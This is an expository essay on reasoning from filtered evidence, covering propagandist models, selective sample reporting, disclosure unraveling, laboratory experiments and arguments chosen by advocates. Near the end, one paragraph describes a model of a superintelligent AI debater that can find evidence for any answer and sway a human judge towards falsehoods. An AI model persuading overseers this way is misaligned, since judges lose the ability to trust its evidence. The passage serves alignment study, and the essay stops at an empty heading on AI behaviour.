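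Weatherall and colleagues describe the result as a tug of war. In each round, the scientists' reports on average multiply a policy maker's probability for B by a factor above 1, and the propagandist's reports by a factor below 1. If the product of the two factors is below 1, further research leaves policy makers more mistaken. A long debate can keep scientists from settling on the wrong theory too soon, but it also gives a winning propagandist more time to mislead policy makers.

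The policy makers sometimes heard about the same trial from both a scientist and the propagandist, and counted it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist was less effective, especially against policy makers who listened to many scientists, but the results were otherwise similar.

In another version, the propagandist pays for his own trials and publishes only those that favour A. Small trials again suit him best. With enough money for 1,000 patients, he could run 1,000 trials of one patient each. If B works 55% of the time, he would have about 450 failures to publish and could hide the 550 successes. A single trial of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour B and leave him with nothing to publish.

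Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by sharing one result for each side in every round. Policy makers who relied only on this journalist still moved towards the truth whenever the scientists did. But they never did better than with two results chosen at random, and often did much worse.

Listening to more sources helps only if they don't all omit the same things. Davis points out that if one reporter mentions heads more often than the others, a listener can notice the difference and allow for it. If social pressure makes all of them leave out the same facts, their reports will agree. As a partial remedy, he suggests that people who filter what they say tell their listeners how they do it.

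Weatherall and colleagues describe their policy makers as updating rationally on all their evidence. But the policy makers treat each result from the propagandist as if nobody had selected it, which is naive conditioning. Suppose B succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time, and in one round the propagandist reports five trials of ten patients each, with 18 successes among the 50 patients. A policy maker who conditions naively on these trials divides her odds that B is better by about 17. If she knew that 20 scientists had tested B that round, and that the propagandist reports every trial with fewer than five successes, she could infer that the other 15 trials had five or more. She would then multiply her odds by about 24 instead.

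The model therefore measures the harm done when a policy maker fails to allow for the filter. It doesn't show that genuine studies can fool a policy maker who knows how the propagandist chooses them and from how many. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers might adjust their updating rule for filtered evidence, but leave how to do this to later work.

### When the best results are more informative

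A listener who allows for selection can sometimes learn more from an advocate's best results than from the same number of results chosen at random. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, prove that this happens with normally distributed errors. Suppose a drug has an unknown effect θ, and each measurement equals θ plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher takes 20 measurements and reports the highest. On average it will be 1.87 above θ, but its standard deviation is only about 0.53, because the highest of 20 normal errors varies much less than a single error. A listener who knows it is the highest of 20 can subtract 1.87 and get a better estimate than one random measurement would give. She would do better still with all 20, whose average has a standard deviation of 0.22.

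The result depends on the shape of the error distribution. With exponential errors, which have a thicker upper tail, the highest of 20 has a standard deviation of 1.26, against 1 for a single error, so selection makes the evidence worse. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2018 draft gives the exact condition for a single reported result. Let F(ε) be the probability that an error is no larger than ε. A larger stock always makes the highest result more informative if the logarithm of −log F(ε) is concave in ε, and always makes it less informative if the logarithm is convex.

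The Gumbel distribution, F(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε)), is the boundary between the two cases. The highest of k Gumbel errors has the distribution

F(ε)^k = exp(−k × exp(−ε)) = F(ε − log k)

This is the original distribution shifted up by log k. A listener who knows k subtracts log k and learns exactly as much as she would from a random result.

The five-of-twenty example gives a different result because each item is either favourable or unfavourable. An advocate with 20 items can nearly always find five that look as good as an item can look, whether or not H is true. When results vary by degrees, no result is the best possible, and the best of 20 still tends to be higher if the drug works. In *Persuasion bias in science*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) found that, in a model with two-valued outcomes, selective reporting hurts an evaluator if accepting the treatment is costly enough.

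Uncertainty about the stock again hurts the listener. The highest of 100 normal errors averages 2.51, so a listener who can't tell whether the researcher took 20 measurements or 100 doesn't know whether to subtract 1.87 or 2.51. According to the 2018 draft, if the errors are Gumbel, any uncertainty about k leaves an evaluator worse off than a random result would. With normal errors she can still gain. In the draft's example, k is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and she does better than with a random result unless she was strongly inclined to accept beforehand.

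Even an evaluator who doesn't know that results are being selected may benefit from the selection. Suppose that a drug's effect is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and that she approves it only if the reported result is above 2. This is the right policy for a random result if approving a useless drug is about seven times as bad as rejecting a good one. If the researcher secretly reports the better of two results, she gains on balance, because she approves 4.5% of useless drugs instead of 2.3% but rejects only 25% of good ones instead of 50%. If he secretly reports the best of 20, she approves 37% of useless drugs and is far worse off than with a random result.

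These theorems describe what a well-informed evaluator could achieve, but people may not behave like one. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment based on this theory. Participants playing researchers selected their samples much as the theory predicts, but those playing evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

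### Whether something happens and how often

Selective reporting does no harm when a single true report settles the question. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In 10,000 flips it will land tails about 100 times, and an advocate could report each of those without mentioning any heads. A listener who thought the advocate was reporting flips at random would conclude that the coin almost always lands tails. But any one of the reports, if true, proves that the coin can land tails, no matter how the advocate chose it.

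The listener also knows from the hundred reports that the coin landed tails at least 100 times. If she knows that there were 10,000 flips, she knows that at least 1% were tails. If she also knows that the advocate would have mentioned every tails, she knows that exactly 1% were. Without the number of flips, she can learn very little from the list about how often the coin lands tails, even if she has checked every entry.

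News reports create the same difficulty on a larger scale. An event that happens to one person in a million on any given day happens about 8,000 times a day among eight billion people, so a newspaper could print a new, accurate example every morning. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* argues that people who read more news may end up knowing less, because the examples they collect are usually true but increasingly unrepresentative. The essay recommends paying attention to trends and averages instead.

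Even a claim that something can happen needs a check reliable enough for the number of cases searched. A check that wrongly confirms one false case in a thousand may be good enough for a case picked in advance. But an advocate who runs it on 10,000 false cases will end up with about ten that pass, and can present any of them as verified. The listener should then ask for a second, independent check on the case the advocate chose.

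The tobacco companies used a true existence claim. According to Weatherall and colleagues, the industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, a scientist at the National Cancer Institute who studied asbestos. His methods were sound, and he showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The committee's motives don't weaken that finding. The industry valued the finding because it could draw attention away from smoking, but the existence of another cause doesn't show how many lung cancers smoking caused.

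## What a source's silence shows

A listener who knows when a source would have spoken can also learn from its silence. Suppose a job applicant's CV doesn't mention French, and before reading it the employer thought she was as likely as not to be fluent. Suppose also that she would have mentioned French with probability 0.9 if she were fluent, and wouldn't have claimed it falsely. A CV without French is then ten times as probable if she isn't fluent, so the employer should lower his probability that she is fluent from 1/2 to 1/11. If the job had no use for languages and a fluent applicant would have mentioned French with probability 0.2, he should lower it only to 4/9.

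### The likelihood ratio of silence

Let s be the probability that the source would have spoken if H is true, and s′ the same probability if H is false. Then

odds of H given silence = prior odds of H × (1 − s) / (1 − s′)

Silence counts against H if s is greater than s′, and for H if s is smaller. A patient whose doctor phones only with bad results should feel a little more confident of a good result after each day without a call.

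Silence is strong evidence only if the source would almost certainly have spoken under one of the two hypotheses. If s is 0.99 and s′ is 0.90, silence divides the odds of H by ten. If s is 0.10 and s′ is 0.01, the difference is the same, but silence lowers the odds by only 9%.

A listener who conditions only on reported facts learns nothing from a source's silence, because the source has reported no fact. All the evidence from silence is in the reporting ratio, which here is the probability that the source would stay silent if the hypothesis were true, divided by the probability that it would stay silent if the hypothesis were false.

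The probabilities after speech and after silence must again average out to the listener's starting probability. If a source speaks on one occasion in a hundred, and its report raises the probability of H from 1/2 to 1, its silence lowers the probability by only about 0.005. Silence from a source that usually speaks can lower the probability much more.

### The unraveling argument

An advocate decides whether to speak by considering what the listener will infer from his silence. Economists have studied this choice through sellers who know more than their buyers. Suppose a seller knows the quality of his product, which buyers think is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. He can prove the quality at no cost or say nothing, but he can't lie. Buyers pay a price equal to the average quality they expect.

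If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 1/2. A seller with quality 0.8 would earn more by proving it and receiving 0.8, and every other seller above 1/2 would also gain by disclosing. Once those sellers disclose, the silent ones have qualities between 0 and 1/2, so buyers pay them only 1/4. Sellers between 1/4 and 1/2 then disclose too, and buyers pay the remaining silent sellers 1/8. After ten rounds, only sellers with a quality below 0.001 are still silent.

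If sellers below some cutoff t stayed silent, their average quality would be t/2, so a seller just below t could nearly double his price by disclosing. The only stable cutoff is therefore zero, and buyers should treat a silent seller as having the worst possible product. Economists call this result unraveling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold 100 apples. If he doesn't say how many are in it, buyers should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six. Grossman stresses that buyers don't need to have dealt with the seller before. They work out what his silence means from his motives, whereas a viewer of Monty Hall's show had to learn the host's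 habits by watching.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result without going through the rounds. A seller can always prove his quality and receive a price equal to it, so no seller accepts less. Buyers pay the average quality of the sellers who make a given statement, so the average price across all sellers must equal their average quality. Since no seller receives less than his product is worth, none can receive more. A seller therefore gains nothing from vagueness or silence. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

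Grossman inferred that when disclosure is free, a law requiring it adds nothing useful to a law against lying. But he urged extreme caution about this policy conclusion, because the theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

### Where the argument can fail

Unraveling depends on four premises: the source can prove what it reports, disclosure is free, listeners know that the source has evidence, and listeners reason about silence as described.

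If a good seller has no way to prove his quality, his silence doesn't distinguish him from a bad one. Grossman mentions a doctor who may know he is the best available but can't prove it to a patient at reasonable cost. Such a seller may still be able to offer a warranty, or make his fee depend on the result.

If disclosure costs money, sellers with the lowest-quality products can do better by staying silent. Suppose proof costs 0.1. A seller at the cutoff t receives t − 0.1 by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent. These are equal when t is 0.2, so sellers below 0.2 stay silent and buyers pay 0.1 for their products. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that the cost has to outweigh the benefit of disclosing. If proof costs a tenth of the product's quality, for example, a seller at any cutoff t above zero keeps 0.9t by disclosing, which is more than t/2, so every seller with quality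 above zero still discloses.

Silence can also mean that a source's evidence is out of date. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), each source has an exact observation of something that keeps changing and can pay to certify how old that observation is. Sources with fresh observations pay, while those whose observations are old enough stay silent.

Now suppose that a fraction n of buyers are naive, meaning that they don't reason about silence and pay 1/2 for any product whose quality they don't know. If the other buyers pay t/2, a silent seller can expect n/2 + (1 − n)t/2. Setting this equal to t gives a cutoff of n/(1 + n). If half the buyers are naive, every seller below 1/3 stays silent. If all buyers are naive, every seller below 1/2 stays silent, and buyers pay 1/2 for products with an average quality of 1/4.

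The argument also depends on the source wanting the listener's estimate to be as high as possible. This is true of a seller, but *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives the example of a buyer who can prove how much she values a product before the seller names his price. If she proves that it is worth 0.8 to her, he can charge her 0.8, so her silence needn't mean that she values it little. The paper finds that in games like this, disclosure can range from full to none.

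### Sources that may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as annual earnings forecasts, that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. He argued that shareholders may not know whether the manager has any such information. A manager who has none can't prove it, so his silence looks the same as that of a manager hiding bad news.

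Suppose the seller has proof of his quality with probability 1/2, and otherwise knows no more than the buyers. Let t be the quality below which a seller with proof stays silent. There are now two kinds of silent seller. Those without proof make up 1/2 of all sellers, and their average quality is 1/2. Those hiding a quality below t make up t/2 of all sellers, and their average quality is t/2. The average quality of all silent sellers is

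(1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) / (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t)

This is also the price that buyers pay a silent seller. A seller with proof of quality t must do equally well by disclosing and by staying silent, so the price must equal t. That gives

t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41

Silence therefore lowers a buyer's estimate from 0.5 to 0.41, not to zero. The fall is modest because about 71% of silent sellers have no proof, and their products are of average quality. The other 29% are hiding their proof. A seller who can prove a quality of 0.3, for example, can now profit by staying silent because buyers can't distinguish him from the other silent sellers.

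Let H be the claim that the quality is above 1/2. If H is true, the seller stays silent only when he has no proof, which has probability 0.5. If H is false, he stays silent with probability 0.91. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore about 0.55, which lowers the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.35.

If the seller has proof with probability p, the same calculation gives a cutoff of √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)), and a fraction 1 − √(1 − p) of silent sellers are withholding proof.

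| Probability that the seller has proof | Expected quality after silence | Share of silent sellers hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

Even a small doubt about whether a seller has proof affects what buyers should infer from silence. If one seller in a hundred has no proof, buyers should still expect a quality of 0.09 from a silent seller, and one silent seller in ten has no proof to withhold.

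*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* concludes that strong scepticism about silence is a mistake when some sources have no information and can't credibly say so. Sellers in that position get less for their products because other sellers conceal information. Their products have an average quality of 0.5 but sell for 0.41. If they could prove that they had nothing to show, buyers would know that every other silent seller was hiding something, and unraveling would start again.

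Milgrom had seen that his result depended on the buyer being able, in effect, to check the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a model in which the salesman holds a random number of pieces of evidence and the buyer can't verify how many, but he didn't pursue it.

### Whether people discount silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unraveling with a simple laboratory game between a sender who has private information and a receiver who doesn't. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. What they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

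*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) built on this design. In the basic version of the game, the sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when it is closer to the true number. If disclosure unravelled, receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender said nothing.

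After silence, receivers guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers. Senders with a 1 or a 2 revealed it only 16.5% of the time, while senders overall revealed their number 57.2% of the time. If the five numbers came up equally often, these rates imply that about 78% of silences hid a 1 or a 2, and the average hidden number was probably around 2. The receivers were therefore conditioning almost naively, so a sender with a low number benefited from saying nothing.

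Farina and Leccese then gave senders two numbers that could be revealed separately. They expected a receiver who saw only one number to wonder why the other was missing. Senders expected this scepticism too, so they disclosed more than before, revealing 33.4% of their 1s and 2s. But receivers weren't more sceptical. They still guessed about 3 for a missing number, and their stated beliefs hardly changed.

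Earlier experiments, which Farina and Leccese review, suggest that receivers' naive guesses only partly explain why senders withhold information. Volker Benndorf and colleagues ruled out such guesses by having a computer play the receiver, and some senders still withheld information they should have disclosed. In other experiments, disclosure moved closer to the theoretical prediction as participants gained experience. Two experiments in which the sender might have no information, as in Dye's model, broadly agreed with the theory. Outside the laboratory, researchers have found restaurants withholding hygiene grades and food companies withholding nutritional information.

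A source may have more evidence than it can show. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k of a salesman's N observations. The salesman reports the k best, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested a version of this model on 414 students in New York.

A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each urn contained balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in the yellow urn these percentages were reversed. The sender saw the urn's colour and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver at most one ball in some sessions and at most three in others. The receiver then stated a probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more the higher this probability was, whatever the colour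 of the urn. Everybody knew N.

When senders had one ball and could show one, they showed it 66% of the time, although the theory predicted at least 78%. When they could choose one ball from 10 or 50, they almost always showed one because, like the advocate with 20 items, they could nearly always find a favourable one. A listener who watches only for silence will therefore not notice that a sender with 50 balls has left out 49.

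Receivers allowed for this, but not enough. When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, the average guess was 0.82, which is what Bayes' rule gives. When the sender had chosen the A from 50 balls, the average guess fell to 0.64. If every sender showed the best ball available, an A chosen from 50 would carry almost no information, and the right guess would be 0.50. Given how senders actually behaved, the experiment's regressions put the best guess at about 0.55. In general, receivers made errors of similar size about hidden evidence and selected evidence, but selection caused more error overall because it was much more common.

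An A from 50 balls was stronger evidence than the theory predicted because a minority of senders avoided misleading people. When the urn was red, they showed their best balls, but when it was yellow, they often showed their worst balls or held back good ones. In the sessions with three balls from a stock of 50, 17% of senders did this. Their omissions helped receivers identify the urn, so Farina and colleagues warn that forcing everyone to disclose could have mixed effects.

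### What the source could have said

To separate errors about selection from errors about the size of the stock, Farina and colleagues told receivers how many balls the sender had. The receivers were therefore too trusting even when they had the information they needed to correct for omissions. The researchers acknowledge that in many real cases the receiver doesn't know this number, and a newspaper reader or a juror usually has to estimate it.

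Grossman observes that if only a few specific facts matter, a buyer can ask the seller about each of them. A seller who has lived in a house for years probably knows whether the roof leaks, so if he avoids a direct question about it, p is close to 1 and the buyer should expect the worst. If nobody asks, he may have said nothing about the roof because it didn't occur to him.

This method requires the buyer to think of the question. A buyer who has never heard of subsidence can't infer anything from a seller's failure to mention it. Grossman accepts that a house can have so many possible defects that a buyer may have "no idea of what to ask", and he thinks a law requiring sellers to disclose every known defect is meant for such cases.

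An omission is easier to interpret when readers can see it. If a company blacks out a passage in its evaluation of its AI system, readers know that it withheld something, although it may have been protecting a trade secret rather than hiding bad news. They would have to guess that anything was missing if the company had deleted the passage without leaving a mark.

Doubt about how many results a source has can also hurt the source. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment and may then run others in private, disclosing only the results he likes. The sender always does worse than if he could promise to run no private experiments, provided that the receiver is uncertain enough about how many he can run and that the sender could gain by running more after the experiment that would otherwise suit him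 best. Such a sender would benefit from showing that he has no other results.

If the source offers no such proof, the listener must rely on her own estimate of what it had. In Dye's model with uniform quality, the expected quality after silence can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on p. A listener with no idea of p knows only that silence isn't good news. She also needs some idea of what the source had when it does speak, as with the advocate's five favourable items, to work out how much to discount for what it left out.

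## Arguments picked by an advocate

A buyer who hears a selected fact about a box usually can't see the facts the seller left out. An argument seems different because she can see and check all its premises and steps. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky says that a buyer who can look at the box can add up the signs herself. If checking an argument is like looking at the box, it shouldn't matter who picked the argument or how many others they rejected first.

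### Argument and authority

Yudkowsky (2007) defends a version of this view in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and gives it a probability of 90%. He gives 10% to an equally surprising claim from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. Then both make full, equally good technical cases, and Arthur finds that all the references check out. Yudkowsky thinks Barry now has at best a minor advantage, as long as Arthur can follow the cases. But if two speakers give Arthur arguments of very different quality and he then learns that they have the same credentials, the one with the better argument keeps a great advantage.

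Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a garden sprinkler. A path is slippery for 90% of the time that the sprinkler is running, and the sprinkler runs for 10% of the night. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore give a slippery path a probability of 9%. If she also knows that the sprinkler is running, the probability is 90%, and the time of day no longer matters, because night affects the path only through the sprinkler. Knowledge of the sprinkler "screens off" knowledge of the night. Yudkowsky supposes that truth leads to good arguments and that good arguments persuade experts, so

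P(H | argument, expert's belief) = P(H | argument)

By the same reasoning, an advocate's motives would be irrelevant once the listener knows how good his argument is. This is clearly right for a deductive proof. If the premises are true and each step is valid, the conclusion is true, even if the advocate discarded many failed proofs first.

Most arguments give reasons that other reasons could outweigh, and an advocate who omits those other reasons is again selecting facts. Yudkowsky accepts this limit. A good authority is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and studying the evidence a lesser authority considered can't make up for what he missed. Yudkowsky would therefore give slightly more weight to a statement about Bayesian probability from E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, than to the same statement from himself. In the comments, he makes an exception for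 global warming, where so many observations are relevant that people who try to check them all will do even worse than those who try to pick an authority. Another commenter objects that people rarely present a full technical case, and that the arguments they do present are often a small fraction of what convinced them.

The equation conditions on the argument's real merits, but a listener knows only that she checked the argument and found no mistake.

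### Mistakes the listener misses

Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes a field in which checking arguments himself was of little use. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and thought it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and the rebuttals to those convinced him again. After several more rounds, he began reading other cranks. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories were incompatible. They variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization or a meteor strike.

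If Alexander found all four of these explanations equally convincing, at least three-quarters of the arguments that convinced him were wrong, because at most one explanation could be true. He could work this out without knowing anything about the ancient Near East. He concludes that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence either way, and he should keep his prior. In this case, that meant believing the professors of archaeology.

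Alexander limits this policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He also sees a drawback to the policy, because although people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become Velikovskians, he thinks only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

Yudkowsky thinks people usually make the opposite mistake of deferring too much to authority when they could partly evaluate the arguments themselves. A commenter replied in 2024 that a single flaw can ruin an argument, and a partial check may miss it. Popular cranks are good debaters, experts often explain things badly, and audiences tend to think they can follow technical arguments when they can't.

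Yudkowsky and Alexander agree that a listener should rely on an argument only if she can judge it, but they disagree about how often she can. How good she needs to be at judging arguments depends on how hard the advocate has searched for them.

### How many arguments the advocate tried

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advocate has a sound argument for H with probability 0.5 if H is true. If H is false, no sound argument for it exists. He also tries N unsound arguments. The listener always accepts a sound argument, and she accepts each unsound one with probability m, independently of the others. The advocate presents an argument she would accept whenever he has one.

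If H is false, she hears a convincing argument unless all N unsound ones fail, which has probability (1 − m)^N. If H is true, the advocate must also lack a sound argument for her to hear nothing convincing. The likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is therefore

[1 − 0.5(1 − m)^N] / [1 − (1 − m)^N]

Let m be 0.05, so she catches 19 unsound arguments in 20. If the advocate tried one unsound argument, the likelihood ratio is 0.525/0.05, or 10.5, and her probability for H rises from 1/2 to 0.91. If he tried 50, the ratio is 0.962/0.923, or about 1.04, and her probability rises only to 0.51. She might hear the same argument in both cases and check it just as carefully.

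Better checking makes convincing arguments informative again. The table gives the likelihood ratio for three values of m.

| Unsound arguments tried | Listener misses 1 in 20 | Listener misses 1 in 100 | Listener misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 51 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 1.8 | 10.7 |

When N × m is small, the ratio is close to 0.5 + 0.5/(N × m). If the advocate tries 50 times as many arguments, the listener has to become about 50 times less likely to miss a mistake to keep the ratio the same. She could also ask a second reader to check the argument. If he also misses one unsound argument in 20, and his errors are independent of hers, m falls to 0.0025 and the ratio for 50 attempts rises from 1.04 to about 4.75. But if he learned the subject from the same books and overlooks the same mistakes, his approval adds nothing.

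A large N helps the advocate only if he can tell which arguments will get past the listener. If he can't, and he presents a sound argument when he has one and otherwise picks an unsound one at random, the ratio for an argument that passes is 10.5, however many he had to choose from. To do better, he needs to try his arguments on people who make the same mistakes as she does. Public debate can do this screening without anyone planning it, because people repeat the arguments that convince them and drop the ones they see through. An argument that reaches the listener after years of this may have been selected from hundreds, even if the person who tells it to her has never looked for another.

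She will seldom know N. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the advocate tried one unsound argument and a 10% chance that he tried 50, the likelihood ratio is about 4.1. The small chance of a wide search has a large effect on the ratio, as it does when the stock of facts is unknown.

If the advocate has no argument that passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 for every value of N and m. The factor (1 − m)^N appears under both hypotheses and cancels, leaving the 0.5 chance that he lacked a sound argument when H is true. A failure after 50 attempts therefore counts against H as much as a failure after one, though it is much less common, with a probability of about 4% if H is true and 8% if H is false.

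An advocate can also hurt his case by presenting a weak argument. Suppose he has a strong argument with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false. Independently, he has a weak one with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.6 if it is false. A listener who found the weak argument by checking for it herself would multiply her odds by 1.5. But an advocate who always leads with his best argument leads with the weak one only when he has no strong one. His leading with it therefore has a likelihood ratio of (0.2 × 0.9)/(0.8 × 0.6), or 0.375, which lowers a probability of 1/2 to 0.27.

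Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) models a listener who reasons about the speaker's goals. The model predicts that weak evidence backfires only if the listener thinks the speaker is trying to persuade her and prefers to give the strongest evidence he has. In an experiment called the Stick Contest, the model fitted people's responses better than the alternatives did.

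A listener who ignores how an advocate selected the evidence can end up believing almost anything. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) models such a listener as a human judge who hears from a superintelligent AI that can always find evidence for the answer it is defending. Each piece of evidence multiplies the judge's odds of that answer against any other by about 2.72, or by 2.72^(1 + λ) if the answer is true. The number λ measures how much easier it is to support the truth than a falsehood, and it can be negative.

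In this model, ten pieces of evidence for a false answer multiply its odds by about 22,000. If an opponent then presents ten for the true answer, the whole exchange multiplies the odds of the true answer against the false one by 2.72^(10λ). The judge moves towards the truth only if λ is positive, and when λ is 0.1 the exchange multiplies those odds by only 2.72. A judge who knew that the AI could find evidence for any answer would learn nothing from its having found some.

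### Logical omniscience

The search model treats a convincing argument as evidence, but in standard probability theory it is hard to see how an argument could be evidence. A coherent reasoner gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and gives every statement at least as much probability as anything that entails it. If she already knows an argument's premises and the conclusion follows from them, she was certain of the conclusion before she heard the argument. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. Real people can learn from proofs because they don't satisfy it.

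Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, wanted Bayesian theory to allow for learning that one statement entails another, because of a puzzle about scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravitation, *h*, by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, *e*, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Because *e* was already known, it had a probability of 1, so P(*h*|*e*) equals P(*h*). The philosopher Clark Glymour concluded that, for a strict Bayesian, old evidence can never support a new theory. Garber replied that scientists in such cases become more confident in *h* because they discover that *h* entails *e*.

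To represent this discovery, Garber treats probability theory as a hand-held calculator for one problem at a time, rather than the program of a robot that does all of science. Within the problem, "*h* entails *e*" is a single sentence with no internal structure, so the reasoner can be unsure of it like any other sentence. The one rule Garber adds is that if she is certain of both *h* and "*h* entails *e*", she must be certain of *e*. He proves that she can obey this rule and the axioms of probability while remaining uncertain about almost every entailment. When she discovers an entailment, she conditions on it in the ordinary way.

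In Garber's numerical example, the reasoner is certain of *e* and divides her belief as follows.

| | h entails *e* | h doesn't entail *e* |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

She starts with a probability of 0.4 for *h*. When she learns that *h* entails *e*, that probability rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Garber proves that discovering an entailment raises the probability of the theory under infinitely many probability assignments. Whether it does so in a given case depends on the scientist's earlier beliefs, and he leaves it to historians to check whether Einstein's were of the right kind.

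With Garber's approach, we can apply the difference between a fact and a report to arguments. Suppose an advocate for h shows the reasoner a derivation of *e* in which she can find no mistake. He always has a valid derivation if one exists, and if none exists, he finds an invalid one that fools her with probability f. Her probability for h should then be

(0.3 + 0.1f) / (0.4 + 0.6f)

The probability is 0.75 if f is 0, and 0.71 if f is 0.05. If he tried 50 invalid derivations and she misses the error in one out of 20, f is about 0.92 and the probability is 0.41. Conditioning on the entailment itself would still give 0.75.

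Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, object that Garber's reasoner is still too good at logic. She has to be certain of every tautology she can build from her sentences with "and", "or" and "not", including ones too complicated for any human to recognise. They add that people fail to see logical consequences because their capacity for reasoning is limited, not because they use a restricted language.

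In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed a more lenient theory, in which anything a person doesn't know to be false counts as possible for her. Skipper and Bjerring think it is too lenient, because it lets her overlook even trivial inferences. They want a theory that describes which conclusions a person can reach with the resources she has. Such a theory would suit a listener facing an advocate, because the advocate is looking for mistakes just beyond her ability to spot.

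Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, denies that any approach like Garber's can solve the problem of old evidence. He thinks Bayesians can deal with it in the classical way. The listener can do without a solution to that problem, as long as she is allowed some doubt about whether the argument in front of her is valid.

### A source that lists theorems

In 2020 the researcher Abram Demski argued that the assumption of logical omniscience causes further trouble for a listener who conditions on reports. He supposes that she believes the source is honest and that she is open-minded, so she gives positive probability to any hypothesis about the source's future claims if a computer could efficiently simulate that hypothesis.

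One of these hypotheses is that the source will list all the theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers). Suppose it begins to do so. The hypothesis makes distinctive predictions, so after finitely many claims her probability for it can rise above 1/2, to 0.6 for example. She must then give a probability of at least 0.6 to any given theorem appearing on the list. Because she thinks the source is honest, she must also give at least 0.6 to that theorem being true, even if nobody has ever stated it, and so at most 0.4 to its negation.

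If a computer could calculate her beliefs, it could separate every sentence that the axioms prove from every sentence they refute. Logicians have shown that no program can do this. So no computer, and presumably no person, could have all the beliefs that Demski describes.

One commenter doubted that honesty or filtered evidence had much to do with the result. He thought the difficulty came from requiring the listener to reason now about everything the source will ever say. Demski replied that, under the Bayesian notion of belief, a listener who believes a hypothesis must immediately believe everything it implies, even if she has had no time to work it out. He agreed that the argument was aimed mainly at orthodox Bayesians, and that for research purposes it would be better to present it as a negative result about what a certain kind of prior can learn.

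Another commenter blamed the honesty condition, because "if the source ever says something, it is true" covers an unlimited future. The listener could instead assume that whatever the source says in the next 1,000 steps is correct. This weaker assumption might be simple enough for her to learn, and she could then correctly answer any question the source had already answered or would answer within those steps. Demski objected that this departs radically from the usual treatment, in which a report of X always implies X. A listener who reasoned this way couldn't conceive of a perfectly honest source.

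The commenter then showed that a listener can learn that the source's past answers are correct, and can separately learn to predict its next answer. But she can't in general combine the two by working out everything the source will eventually say and believing all of it now.

Demski's result therefore rules out perfect sophisticated conditioning for a source whose reports could be anything and never end. The result doesn't prevent such conditioning when there are few possible reports, as with the die or the three doors. It also doesn't prevent a listener who has heard one argument from estimating how many the advocate tried and how often she misses a mistake, the two numbers she needs for the search model.

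## Selected evidence about how AI systems behave

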